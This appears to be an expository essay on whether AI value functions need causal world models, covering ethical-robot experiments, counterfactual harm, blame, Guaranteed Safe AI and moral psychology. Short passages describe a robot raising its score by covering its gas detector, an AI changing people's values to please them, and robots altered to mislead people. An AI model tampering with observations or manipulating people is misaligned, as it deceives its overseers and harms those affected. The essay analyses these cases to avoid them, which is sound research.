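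A bathroom with ten states and three actions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies, so the observer gains about 15.8 bits. Writing down the policy takes the same number of bits. A robot with one fixed value function can therefore act perfectly in an unchanging bathroom using only a list with one action for each state. It needs some information about the environment, but much less than a full world model, which would require 270 separate probabilities.

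This supports the model-free side of the argument, as long as the environment stays the same. If a manufacturer changed a product's ingredients, the robot's list could become wrong even though the robot's values had not changed. The robot would then need a source for a new list.

### The same values in changed conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep the same utility function while the environment changes. This is closer to the situation explicit values are usually meant for, where a machine's values should still apply in new conditions. The paper proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model.

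In this setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and a fixed function scores the result. The agent then faces *local interventions*, each of which changes a variable without regard to the others, for instance by setting it to a fixed value or reversing it. An intervention can also happen only with some probability. The agent knows which intervention has been made, and its *regret* is the difference between its expected score and the best possible expected score.

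Suppose a robot has to decide whether to warn people about gas. If a false warning has a loss of 1 and a failure to warn about real gas has a loss of 9, the robot should warn whenever the chance of gas is above 10%. In normal conditions, it could warn whenever the gas detector flashes, without any information about whether gas causes the flashing or the flashing causes gas.

Now suppose somebody removes the detector's battery. If gas causes the flashing, the lack of flashing is no longer evidence about gas, and the robot should rely on how common gas is in that bathroom. If the flashing caused the gas, the lack of flashing would mean that the air was safe. The robot needs to know the direction of cause and effect to respond correctly to this and similar changes.

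An examiner can also work out probabilities by gradually changing the conditions. Suppose the battery has been removed, and somebody releases gas with probability q and otherwise leaves the room alone. The total chance of gas is then q + (1 − q)g, where g is the usual chance. If a perfect robot starts warning when q reaches 0.05, the total must be 0.1 at that point, so g is about 0.053. Richens and Everitt's proof similarly uses mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

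They prove three results:

- If the agent makes optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions, its policies determine the causal relations and probabilities of every variable that affects the score. This holds for almost all decision problems of the kind they study. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which changing a variable leaves the expected score the same.
- If the agent has a small regret, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.
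- Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret after such changes.

These results apply only when the agent's decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine the score. This condition covers most prediction tasks, as well as a robot that issues warnings about gas, since a warning does not change the air. It excludes the robot that chooses whether to mix the products, because mixing puts gas in the room. The list of changes is also very demanding. A real robot might encounter only a few of them, and the proof does not show that it would need the full causal model for those.

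Richens and colleagues conclude that the transition function is enough for pursuing new goals in the same conditions, but that adapting to new conditions requires more knowledge.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

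An agent that acts at random reveals less about its environment. If the robot tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise, it would succeed half the time whatever the value of k, so its failure rate would never exceed 0.5, but the examiner would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and the examiner looks for the point where the robot becomes more likely to raise its left arm than its right. The error still falls towards zero as the goals get longer, but the guarantee is weaker. For p = 0.5, depth 51 and no failures, the limit on the error is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

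Cifuentes also finds that much simpler goals are enough if the agent does not act at random. The alternative "gas at most three times in ten" covers every order in which that could happen. The new procedure uses only pairs such as "gas on one pour" and "no gas on four pours in a row". If p is 0.3, the first has a chance of 0.3 and the second 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so a perfect robot pursues the first. If the second alternative is instead no gas on three pours in a row, its chance is 0.343 and the robot pursues that. These two choices show that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318. Because the goals are simpler, the result applies to less versatile agents than the original theorem.

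The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret, because the proof works even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it happens to pour the required number of times. Its only informed choice is which alternative to attempt, and it may achieve its goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

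The examiner's goals also refer to the true states, such as whether there is gas in the room. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need the true transition probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, those probabilities would not affect its choices.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states differently, by assuming that the environment can be reset so that an examiner can recreate the same history and question the agent again. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. The resets can be approximate, which adds a small error but greatly reduces the data needed. A cleaning robot's model of this kind could predict every flash of the detector and still leave out a toxic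 gas that the detector cannot sense.

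## What must the world model represent?

What a world model must represent depends on what the value function scores. A robot that only has to prevent injuries needs to predict how people and objects will move and react. If its values also treat causing an injury as worse than failing to prevent one, it also needs to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. In either case, the model has to represent people and injuries so that the value function can score outcomes involving them.

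### Physical dynamics

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that simulates each of its possible actions before it moves. The robot, A, has to cross an arena without falling into a hole, while a second robot, H, heads straight for it. H stands in for a person who has not noticed the danger. The hole is virtual, a 60 cm square whose position the researchers gave to A but not to H.

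Every half second, an overhead tracking system reports where the robots are. A simulator on a nearby laptop then tests about 30 places A could move to, simulating ten seconds of both robots' movement for each. It runs about 600 times faster than real time, so it can simulate the 300 seconds needed in half a second.

To illustrate the choice, the paper scores danger in a simplified case as 0 for safety, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

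| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | A collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever A does, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous to the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and risks a collision. The physical robot used continuous scores for positions instead of these three numbers, but it also prioritized rescuing H.

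On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. With H in the arena, A drove into H's path, and H's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole every time. The researchers then added a second stand-in for a person, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, A rescued one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

According to Winfield's blog post about the experiment, A had enough time to rescue at least one of the two robots. But it would start towards one, detect that the other was in danger, and turn, losing the time it needed to reach either. A predicted the other robots' movements well enough. But it simulated each action for ten seconds and chose again twice a second, so its simulations didn't include the time it would lose by changing course. A robot's world model may therefore need to predict the robot's own future choices.

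Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used humanoid robots and a more detailed model of the person. The model assumes that the person walks in a straight line, is less safe the closer they get to a dangerous place, stops within half a metre of the robot, and wants the robot to follow orders. It predicts the person's safety as:

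safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The variable d is the distance in metres between the dangerous place and the point where the person is likely to end up. The person's safety is 0.92 at half a metre and 0.5 at a quarter of a metre. At 0.75 or lower, which means within about 36 cm, the robot ignores its orders and its own safety and does whatever is best for the person. In four experiments, the robot avoided danger when nobody needed it, entered danger when ordered to, blocked the person's way to a dangerous place, and delayed an order until it had blocked the way. The experiments did not include a second person. To reduce needless switching, the robot changed course only if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2.

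These results depend on the stand-in behaving as the model assumes. It walked in a straight line and stopped half a metre from the robot, but a real person might step around the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of the person to be the hardest part to build. They argue that it only has to be as complex as the robot and its job require, so a robot that lifts patients might need a model of bodily comfort but little else about people.

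A good model of people can also be used to pursue bad values. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had a robot watch a stand-in for a person choose between two buttons, one of which brought a reward. The robot had information about which one, and it predicted that the person would go wherever it pointed. Three versions of the robot made predictions in the same way but scored the outcomes differently. The first scored the person's predicted outcome, and it pointed out the right button when the person headed for the wrong one. The second, which differed by one line of code, scored the robot's own outcome and went to the right button itself. The third gave the person's outcome a minus sign and pointed people away from the right button.

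In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield suggests that an ethics based on consequences is the most practical kind to build, because a simulation can estimate consequences. But people often judge an act by whether its result would have happened anyway, as well as by the result itself, and a simulation of what each action leads to may not show this.

### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

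A world model can answer three kinds of question about gas in the bathroom:

- *Prediction:* The detector is flashing. How likely is it that there is gas in the room?
- *Intervention:* How likely would gas be if the robot poured ammonia into the bucket?
- *Counterfactual:* The robot poured the ammonia, and somebody was hurt. Would they have been hurt if it had not poured?

Winfield's robots answer the second kind of question. A counterfactual is harder because it concerns one particular case and takes what happened in that case as given. The usual tool is a *structural causal model*, in which a function sets each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term represents everything else that affects the variable, such as whether the injured person already had weak lungs. To answer the question, one infers the noise terms from what happened, changes the robot's action, and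 recalculates the result with the same noise.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why this matters with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If each treatment works equally often in patients who would have lived and patients who would have died, the results for 100 patients are:

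| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Treatments 1 and 2 each save 80 patients out of 100, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have recovered. A trial that recorded only survival could not reveal this difference, and a transition function could not either, because it gives the same probability of survival for both. Recording the cause of death would help by showing that treatment 2 killed 20 people, but it would not show that 10 of them would have lived without treatment.

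Richens, Beard and Thompson define the harm of an action by comparing the actual outcome y with the outcome y* that would have followed a default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, V(y*) − V(y))

The sum runs over the possible values of y*. Because of the maximum, only cases in which the person would otherwise have been better off count as harm. Benefit has the same formula with y and y* swapped inside the maximum. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while treatment 2 has 0.4 and 0.1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is also the improvement in expected value over no treatment. Richens, Beard and Thompson prove that the two are always equal. A system that maximises expected value can therefore choose an action that causes more harm if the benefit rises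 by the same amount.

To make a system avoid harm, designers choose a number λ and subtract λ × harm from the value of each outcome. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Giving a death under treatment 2 a lower score than a death under treatment 1 might be easier, but it works only while each drug keeps working the same way. Suppose the manufacturers swap how the two drugs work. The survival rates are still 80%, so a system that retrained on new survival data would not detect the swap, and the penalty would steer it towards treatment 1, which now kills people who would otherwise have lived. Richens, Beard and Thompson prove more generally that if a person's preferences depend on outcomes to a modest degree, any function that scores only actions, circumstances and actual outcomes can recommend needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment.

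The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. The proposed alternative also needs information that is hard to get. In the example of the altered drugs, a harm-averse system would make the same mistake unless it found out how the drugs now work. The survival rates alone show only that, out of every 100 patients, a treatment kills between 0 and 20 who would otherwise have lived. The paper mostly assumes that the causal model is known, though it also discusses how to calculate an upper limit on harm when the model is unknown.

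An agent with a causal model can reduce harm substantially with little loss of benefit. Richens, Beard and Thompson used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, and measured harm relative to taking no drug. The dose with the greatest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have responded to different doses, which nobody can observe directly.

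Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has $80 in an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, even though the trade can only help her, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment. It treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return, because it compares each action with leaving the investment alone.

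Whether an action is harmful depends on the default action it is compared with. For a drug, the default could be a placebo or the usual treatment, and the drug may be harmless compared with one but harmful compared with the other. A causal model can calculate the comparison but cannot determine which default to use.

### Cause, blame and intention

Comparing an outcome with its alternative can also miss obvious causes. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his rock if she had not. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken either way. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a definition of *actual cause* that handles this case correctly. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and, with some other facts held as they were, the outcome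 would not have happened without the event. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw. A cause must also contain nothing superfluous, so dropping a cigarette and sneezing is not an actual cause of a fire that the cigarette alone would have started.

Causing something bad does not always deserve blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how blameworthy an action a is for an outcome by comparing it with each alternative a′:

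blame = max(0, P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is how much more a′ would cost the agent than a, or zero if it would cost no more. The number N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The action's overall blameworthiness is the highest figure among the alternatives. The robot's blameworthiness for an injury from mixing the cleaning products is 0.299 if both options cost the same, given the earlier risks of 0.3 for mixing and 0.001 for bleach alone. If bleach alone cost 20 more and N were 100, the blameworthiness would be about 0.24. The cost term explains why we do not blame a man who could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life.

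Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend using the probabilities the agent should have had to judge blame. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings is to blame even if they believe it is safe. By the same reasoning, the robot that estimated the injury risk of mixing at 0.0005 would be almost blameless by its own model, but its makers could be at fault for giving it that model.

This definition compares the probable outcomes of each action before anyone acts, so predicting the effects of interventions is enough to calculate it. Treatments 1 and 2 therefore both get zero blameworthiness for a death, since no available alternative has a lower death rate. Telling them apart requires the counterfactual measure of harm. The definition also gives strange results for groups. If many people overfish and the stock collapses, each may get very little blame, because one person's restraint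 would hardly have mattered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the group as a single agent first and then dividing the blame, but they leave the details to further research.

Identifying an agent's intentions requires counterfactuals. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to act had that thing been settled in advance. In the trolley problem, an agent pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. The agent would not pull the lever if the five were going to be safe anyway, so it intends to save them. It would still pull the lever if the one person were going to die anyway, so that death is a side effect. To apply this test, a model has to combine the results of two incompatible actions. For example, it has to represent a case where the agent leaves the lever alone but the one person's fate is what it would have been if the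 agent had pulled it.

In a variant of the problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. If that person were going to be hit anyway, the five would be safe without the lever. So by the same test, the agent does intend to affect what happens to that person. This fits the usual finding that people judge pulling the lever less acceptable in this version.

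Some cases need a more complicated test. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it to kill one if the other were going to die anyway, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of results that would leave him no reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. The answer also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

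### Learning to avoid blame

These definitions can also shape what a system learns. Herlau (2022) tests this in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* with a story about a camper, Albert, in a dry forest. A safe campsite gives him a reward of 10. An unsafe one is easier to reach and gives 20, but his campfire there will burn down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. A pyromaniac will burn down the forest whatever Albert does, so the totals are −90 for camping safely, −80 for camping unsafely and −100 for not camping. An agent that maximises reward therefore learns to camp unsafely and start the fire.

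Herlau's method changes the penalty. When the forest burns, the algorithm uses a causal diagram to find the actual causes of the fire. The version of the definition it uses also allows other facts to change, so it can ask what would have happened if the pyromaniac had done nothing. Both the unsafe campfire and the pyromaniac then count as causes. For each one, the algorithm estimates how much the agent hastened it:

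blame = 1 − (expected time until the event) / (longest expected time if the agent tries to delay it)

If an action brings an event forward from ten steps away to one, the blame is 0.9. The agent receives the fire penalty multiplied by its highest blame for any one cause. Herlau bases blame on time because simple probabilities would be misleading. Albert can prevent the pyromaniac from burning the forest by burning it first, so probabilities would make the pyromaniac's crime look like something Albert controls.

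In the simplest version of the test, agents trained this way camped safely and averaged −90.0, while agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning averaged −80.0. The estimated blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac. In a noisier version, the blame for the campfire fell to 0.741, but the agents still learned to camp safely.

The forest burns down in every case, so the new agent does not save any trees. Whether it behaves better depends on whether causing a fire matters apart from the fire itself, and someone who cares only about outcomes could reasonably prefer the unsafe campsite. Herlau also supplied the causal diagram and specified which states of the environment corresponded to its variables, so the agent learned only which variables it could influence. That division of labour is reasonable in an example this simple, but few real situations come with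 a causal diagram.

### Scoring what the system sees or what it infers

In these experiments the researchers chose the variables, including the hole, the patient's survival and the burning forest. A system that learns its own model has no variable labeled "injury". Its designers then have to decide whether the value function should score what the system observes or what it infers about the world.

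Observations are easier to score but also easier to manipulate. Suppose the cleaning robot gets +1 for clean tiles and −100 whenever its gas detector flashes. It could cover the detector and then mix the products. The covered detector never flashes, so mixing scores 0.95, compared with 0.80 for using bleach alone. The alternative is to score the states that the model infers from everything observed so far:

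value = Σₛ P(s | observations and actions so far) × V(s)

In this formula, s is a possible state of the room, such as one with gas in it. A robot whose model represents the detector only as an indicator of gas will predict that covering the detector does nothing to the gas, so covering it does not make mixing more attractive.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) calls functions of the second kind *model-based utility functions* and argues that they avoid "self-delusion", in which an agent improves its score by tampering with its own observations. The argument holds only if the model correctly identifies which variables are indicators. If the robot had learned to treat the flashing itself as the hazard, covering the detector would still look like an improvement.

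Model-based functions also require someone to find the right variables in the model. Hibbard compares a self-driving car with an imagined AI that talks to everyone on Earth. People largely designed the car's model of roads and pedestrians, so they can write specific safeguards into it, such as waiting for a cyclist to pass. The second AI would learn a model of human society too complex for anyone to understand, so its designers could not add safeguards in the same way.

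Hibbard proposes learning human values statistically instead of writing them as rules. But a system that scores outcomes by people's values can raise its score by changing what people value. To prevent this, Hibbard suggests a function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. For example, the robot could judge next year's bathroom by what the owners want now, so it would gain nothing by persuading them to enjoy the smell of chloramine. This removes one motive for manipulation, but it raises the question of how the system should respond when people change their minds for good reasons.

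### When the model's categories change

Finding the right variable once may not be enough, because a system that keeps learning can replace its variables with better ones. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An *ontology* here is the set of things and states that a model represents. If the value function refers to states in the old ontology, it may have no definite meaning in the new one.

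Suppose the robot's first model divides air into "clean" and "toxic", and its value function scores clean air 0 and toxic air −100. A better model replaces these categories with the concentrations of many gases. The robot now predicts the air more accurately, but its value function has no scores for the new states. One approach de Blanc explores is to translate each new state into a mixture of old states, choosing the translation that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. If a new state translates to 0.2 toxic and 0.8 clean, its score is −20.

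This gives a definite answer, but two states can behave alike in a model and still differ in ways people care about. An odourless gas that causes illness years later might behave like clean air in every prediction the old model could make. The translation would then score the gas at zero, although the people who wrote the value function would have objected to it.

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that a similar gap exists between people and machines from the start. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, most of which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to see the friend smile. To act on that wish, a machine has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the friend's happiness, and its model may not contain anything that does.

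The person's model can also be wrong. The smoker discussed earlier, who believed that smoking was harmless, was wrong about a real thing. Somebody who wants to keep the ghost in the attic content is a harder case, because no state of the world would fulfill that wish. The machine could try to satisfy a related wish, such as feeling safe at home, but it would need some basis for choosing that one, which a more accurate world model would not provide.

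### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an approach to AI safety centred on an explicit world model. Developers would need a mathematical world model, a *safety specification* that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may concern probabilities, for example that the chance of an injury stays below one in a million.

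*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, an early study of Winfield's design, has all three components on a very small scale. It replaces the arena with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. Two simulated people each have a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step, and a program called a model checker examines every possible sequence of events. The checker proved that a person never falls in if the robot believes they are in danger and has a clear path to them. It could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person.

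Even this result depends on where everyone starts. When both people were in danger at once, the robot might have had to abandon one of them, but in this layout the hole always blocked its path to the second person. The grid also leaves out the problem that made the physical robot fail. The simulated robot can reach any square in a single step, so it cannot lose time by changing course. The proof is correct about the grid, but engineers who relied on it would have had no warning of the 14 runs in which the real robot rescued nobody.

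Critics doubt that anyone can close this gap for systems that act in the wider world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and carry over to physical systems only as far as the model and the data about initial conditions are accurate. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have.

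Supporters can reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can include estimates of its own uncertainty, and the system can assume the worst where information is missing. A cleaning robot could treat every untested mixture as toxic without a model of chemistry. This works best for narrow tasks with well-understood hazards. On broader tasks, a cautious system would have to refuse more often, and its specification would have to include more concepts that are hard to define mathematically, such as injury or manipulation.

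Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. As of 2026, the approach is still being researched, and no general-purpose AI system operates under such a guarantee.

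## Do people and judgement-trained systems rely on a causal model too?

A system can learn verdicts without being told about consequences. But most people who call it dangerous to mix bleach with ammonia have heard that the mixture gives off toxic gas. If people predict consequences before they judge, their verdicts partly reflect a causal model, and a system may need a similar model to predict those verdicts in varied cases.

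### Scoring acts and scoring outcomes

Psychologists study this with dilemmas that have the same outcome but get different verdicts. One is the trolley problem from the previous section, in which someone can flip a switch to send the trolley down a side track, killing one person instead of five. In another version, they have to push somebody off a footbridge to block the trolley. Both actions kill one person to save five, so the number of deaths cannot explain why most people approve of flipping the switch but only a small minority approve of pushing.

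*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) explains people's different judgements of the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem by distinguishing model-based from model-free learning. A model-based process predicts consequences, so it favours saving the five in both versions. A model-free process relies on scores stored from past experience. Pushing people has a low score because it has mostly led to distress and punishment. Flipping switches has no such history, so the two processes conflict only in the footbridge version.

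Earlier theories held that people refuse to push because of emotion and are willing to sacrifice one person because of reasoning. Cushman objects that each response requires both emotion and reasoning. Someone who wants to save the five has to care about them as well as count them, and someone horrified by pushing has to recognise what kind of act it is.

Psychologists can tell the two processes apart with a *devaluation* test. In one such test, researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed them until they lost interest in eating. Under some conditions, the rats went back to pressing, as they would if they had only stored a high score for it. Rats that predicted food would have had no reason to press. Under other conditions, their behaviour fitted prediction better, which suggests that rats have both processes.

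Model-free scores depend on context, so swinging a hammer at a nail can score well and swinging it at a shin badly. Cushman cites evidence that people can also acquire these scores without performing the act, by watching others, by instruction, or by finding out what another choice would have led to. In the last case, a causal model supplies the result that trains the stored score, much as a simulator does for the cleaning robot.

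### Means and side effects

The footbridge case differs from the side track case in two ways. It involves physical force, and the victim's body stops the trolley, so the harm is a means of saving the five. On the side track, the death is only a side effect. According to research that Cushman cites, the distinction between means and side effect accounts for about half of the gap between the verdicts. In a trapdoor version, a switch drops a man from the footbridge onto the track, so he is used as a means but nobody pushes him. People judge this less harshly than pushing him but more harshly than diverting the trolley.

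Cushman's explanation is that the model-free process can assign value to choosing a goal as well as to making a bodily movement. Using the man to stop the trolley requires adopting the goal of harming him, and past attempts to harm people have usually turned out badly. Diverting the trolley doesn't require that goal.

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, offers a different explanation that adds a third, "Pavlovian" system, which automatically withdraws from anything that predicts a bad result. She suggests that each system in effect votes for an act. The Pavlovian system can also interfere with planning. When the search along one branch of possible consequences reaches something bad, the system cuts that search short, which reduces the weight of everything on the branch.

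To illustrate, let saving five people score +5 and killing one score −1, and suppose that this "pruning" halves the weight of any branch that contains a death:

| Case | Value without pruning | Value with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Death is a side effect | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Death is a means | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 |

A death that is a side effect has its own branch, so pruning leaves the value of the five lives intact. When the death is a means, the five survive only because of it, so pruning also discounts the value of their lives.

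Crockett notes that her account fits several earlier findings. Stress and raised serotonin both make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, while damage to the medial prefrontal cortex makes them more willing. Because these findings came before her account, they support it less strongly than a confirmed new prediction would.

In both explanations, causal information matters more than the contrast between acts and outcomes suggests, because even a verdict that goes against the best outcome can depend on a causal model. To tell whether a death is a means or a side effect, a person has to represent what stops the trolley. In Crockett's account, the model-based system first turns the story into a tree of acts and outcomes, and the Pavlovian system then reacts to parts of that tree.

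### Reluctance to perform harmless acts

If people score acts separately from outcomes, some acts should feel bad even when they are certain to be harmless. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this on 108 volunteers. One group performed five mock-violent acts, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer, firing a disabled replica gun into an experimenter's face and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do so. A third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The experimenter emphasised each time that nobody would be hurt.

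The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels constrict under stress. During preparation, it rose by an average of 75 in people about to perform the violent acts, 34 in those about to watch them and 29 in those about to perform the harmless movements. The difference between performing and watching matters most because watching should remind people of injuries just as much, so thoughts of a victim would not explain why performing was more stressful.

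The evidence has some weaknesses. Equipment failures and other problems left the researchers without usable physiological data for about a third of the volunteers. People who performed the violent acts also reported no more negative feeling than people who watched.

The link to moral judgement is less direct. Volunteers with stronger physical reactions were less willing to approve of sacrificing one person for several, but the correlation was modest (−0.32 among 71 people). Which acts people had performed or watched made no significant difference to their later verdicts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people are averse to the acts, but not the claim that this aversion causes people to condemn those acts.

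Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) compared aversion to actions with aversion to outcomes more directly. They asked people how upset they would feel about harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about harm they had not caused, such as seeing a footballer break a leg. Aversion to the acts strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person for several, even when people answered the questions about aversion and about sacrifice two years apart. Aversion to the outcomes predicted it weakly or not at all.

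### Is aversion enough for a moral verdict?

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, argues that these results do not explain why someone who dislikes an act would also think it wrong. Her example is Sam, who goes to the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam may be unable to enter a café again, but he won't think other people are wrong to drink coffee in one. Similarly, the volunteers who smacked the doll presumably did not think they had done wrong.

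Ayars suggests that people also need to recognise that the act breaks a moral rule. This could also explain Miller and colleagues' results, since people who care strongly about a rule against harm may dislike both breaking it and pretending to. She cites Greene and colleagues' finding that physical force makes a verdict harsher only if the agent intends the harm. A stored aversion to pushing would not by itself explain why the effect of force depends on intention.

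Her other main objection is that if people learned the aversion from the results of pushing, those with different experiences of pushing should reach different verdicts. But about 90% of people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, including people from very different cultures, and so do children as young as three. Boys also use and watch more violence than girls, so they should associate it with more bad results. Yet in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person in such cases.

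These comparisons are indirect, since men and women differ in many other ways. Defenders of the theory could also say that a little experience of pushing is enough, and that almost every child gets it. Ayars accepts that this is possible but says it needs evidence. Cushman also predicts that typical ways of causing harm will seem worse than unusual ones, which is easier to test. But Greene and colleagues found that people condemn pushing the man with a long pole just as much as pushing him by hand.

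Cushman accepts that people do not learn every aversion this way. The aversion to incest between siblings seems to be partly innate, and people often apply rules such as a ban on lying through deliberate thought. The objections count more against the idea that past rewards and punishments explain the verdicts than against the distinction between valuing acts and valuing outcomes. If Ayars is right about rules, people also need a causal model to apply the rule against intentional harm, because they have to work out what the agent was trying to bring about.

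### Predicting verdicts from intentions and causes

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a computational model. The model represents a dilemma as a diagram of choices, events and the values an agent places on the results, then calculates the agent's best plan. To identify which results the agent intended, it removes parts of the diagram and checks whether the plan changes, a counterfactual test like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

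Observers usually do not know what an agent wants, so the program infers this from the act. It considers many possible combinations of desires and social norms, and keeps those that would have led the agent to act as they did. The proportion of these in which the agent intended harm gives a probability, P. The program then combines this with the number of lives at stake:

permissibility = w × σ(7(0.3 − P)) + (1 − w) × σ(0.3 × net lives saved)

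Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and w is the weight given to intention. If an act saves five people and kills one, the lives term is σ(1.2), or about 0.77. With w at 0.5, the act's permissibility is about 0.79 if P is 0.1, but only 0.39 if P is 0.9.

The model accounts for differences in people's judgements that the number of deaths can't explain, including their harsher verdict when the side track loops back. In the researchers' experiment, people strongly condemned diverting the trolley from one stranger towards two, but found the same choice permissible if the one person was the agent's brother. Both choices lead to one extra death, so the lives term is 0.43 in each case. The model explains the difference by inferring that the agent wanted to save a brother, not to kill two strangers.

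Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that the model also explains people's judgements quantitatively. This is evidence that people combine causes, intentions and outcomes in roughly this way, but not that they perform the same calculation. The dilemmas also stated what each switch did, so people did not have to work out the causal structure themselves.

*Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) used videos instead. In each one, an agent, another character and a fireball move around a simple scene. The fireball burns the other character, who cannot see it, but does not burn the agent. In the paper's model, people infer how much the agent wants to cause harm from the physical effort the agent puts into causing it, and blame the agent accordingly.

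An earlier theory held that people judge such scenes directly from visible features, such as how far the agent travels. Distance and effort usually go together, so many scenes fit both theories. The theories make different predictions if the agent runs in circles before pushing someone into the fireball. The earlier theory would count the extra distance, but Sosa and colleagues' model would not, because the extra running does nothing to cause the harm. Their two experiments supported the model's predictions, including in scenes like those used to support the earlier theory.

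People sometimes also consider situations that nobody expects to happen. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2021) modelled how people use the question "What if everybody did that?" to make moral judgments. In the earlier overfishing case, a model that predicted only the effects of one person's fishing would miss a reason to disapprove of it, namely what would happen if everybody fished that way.

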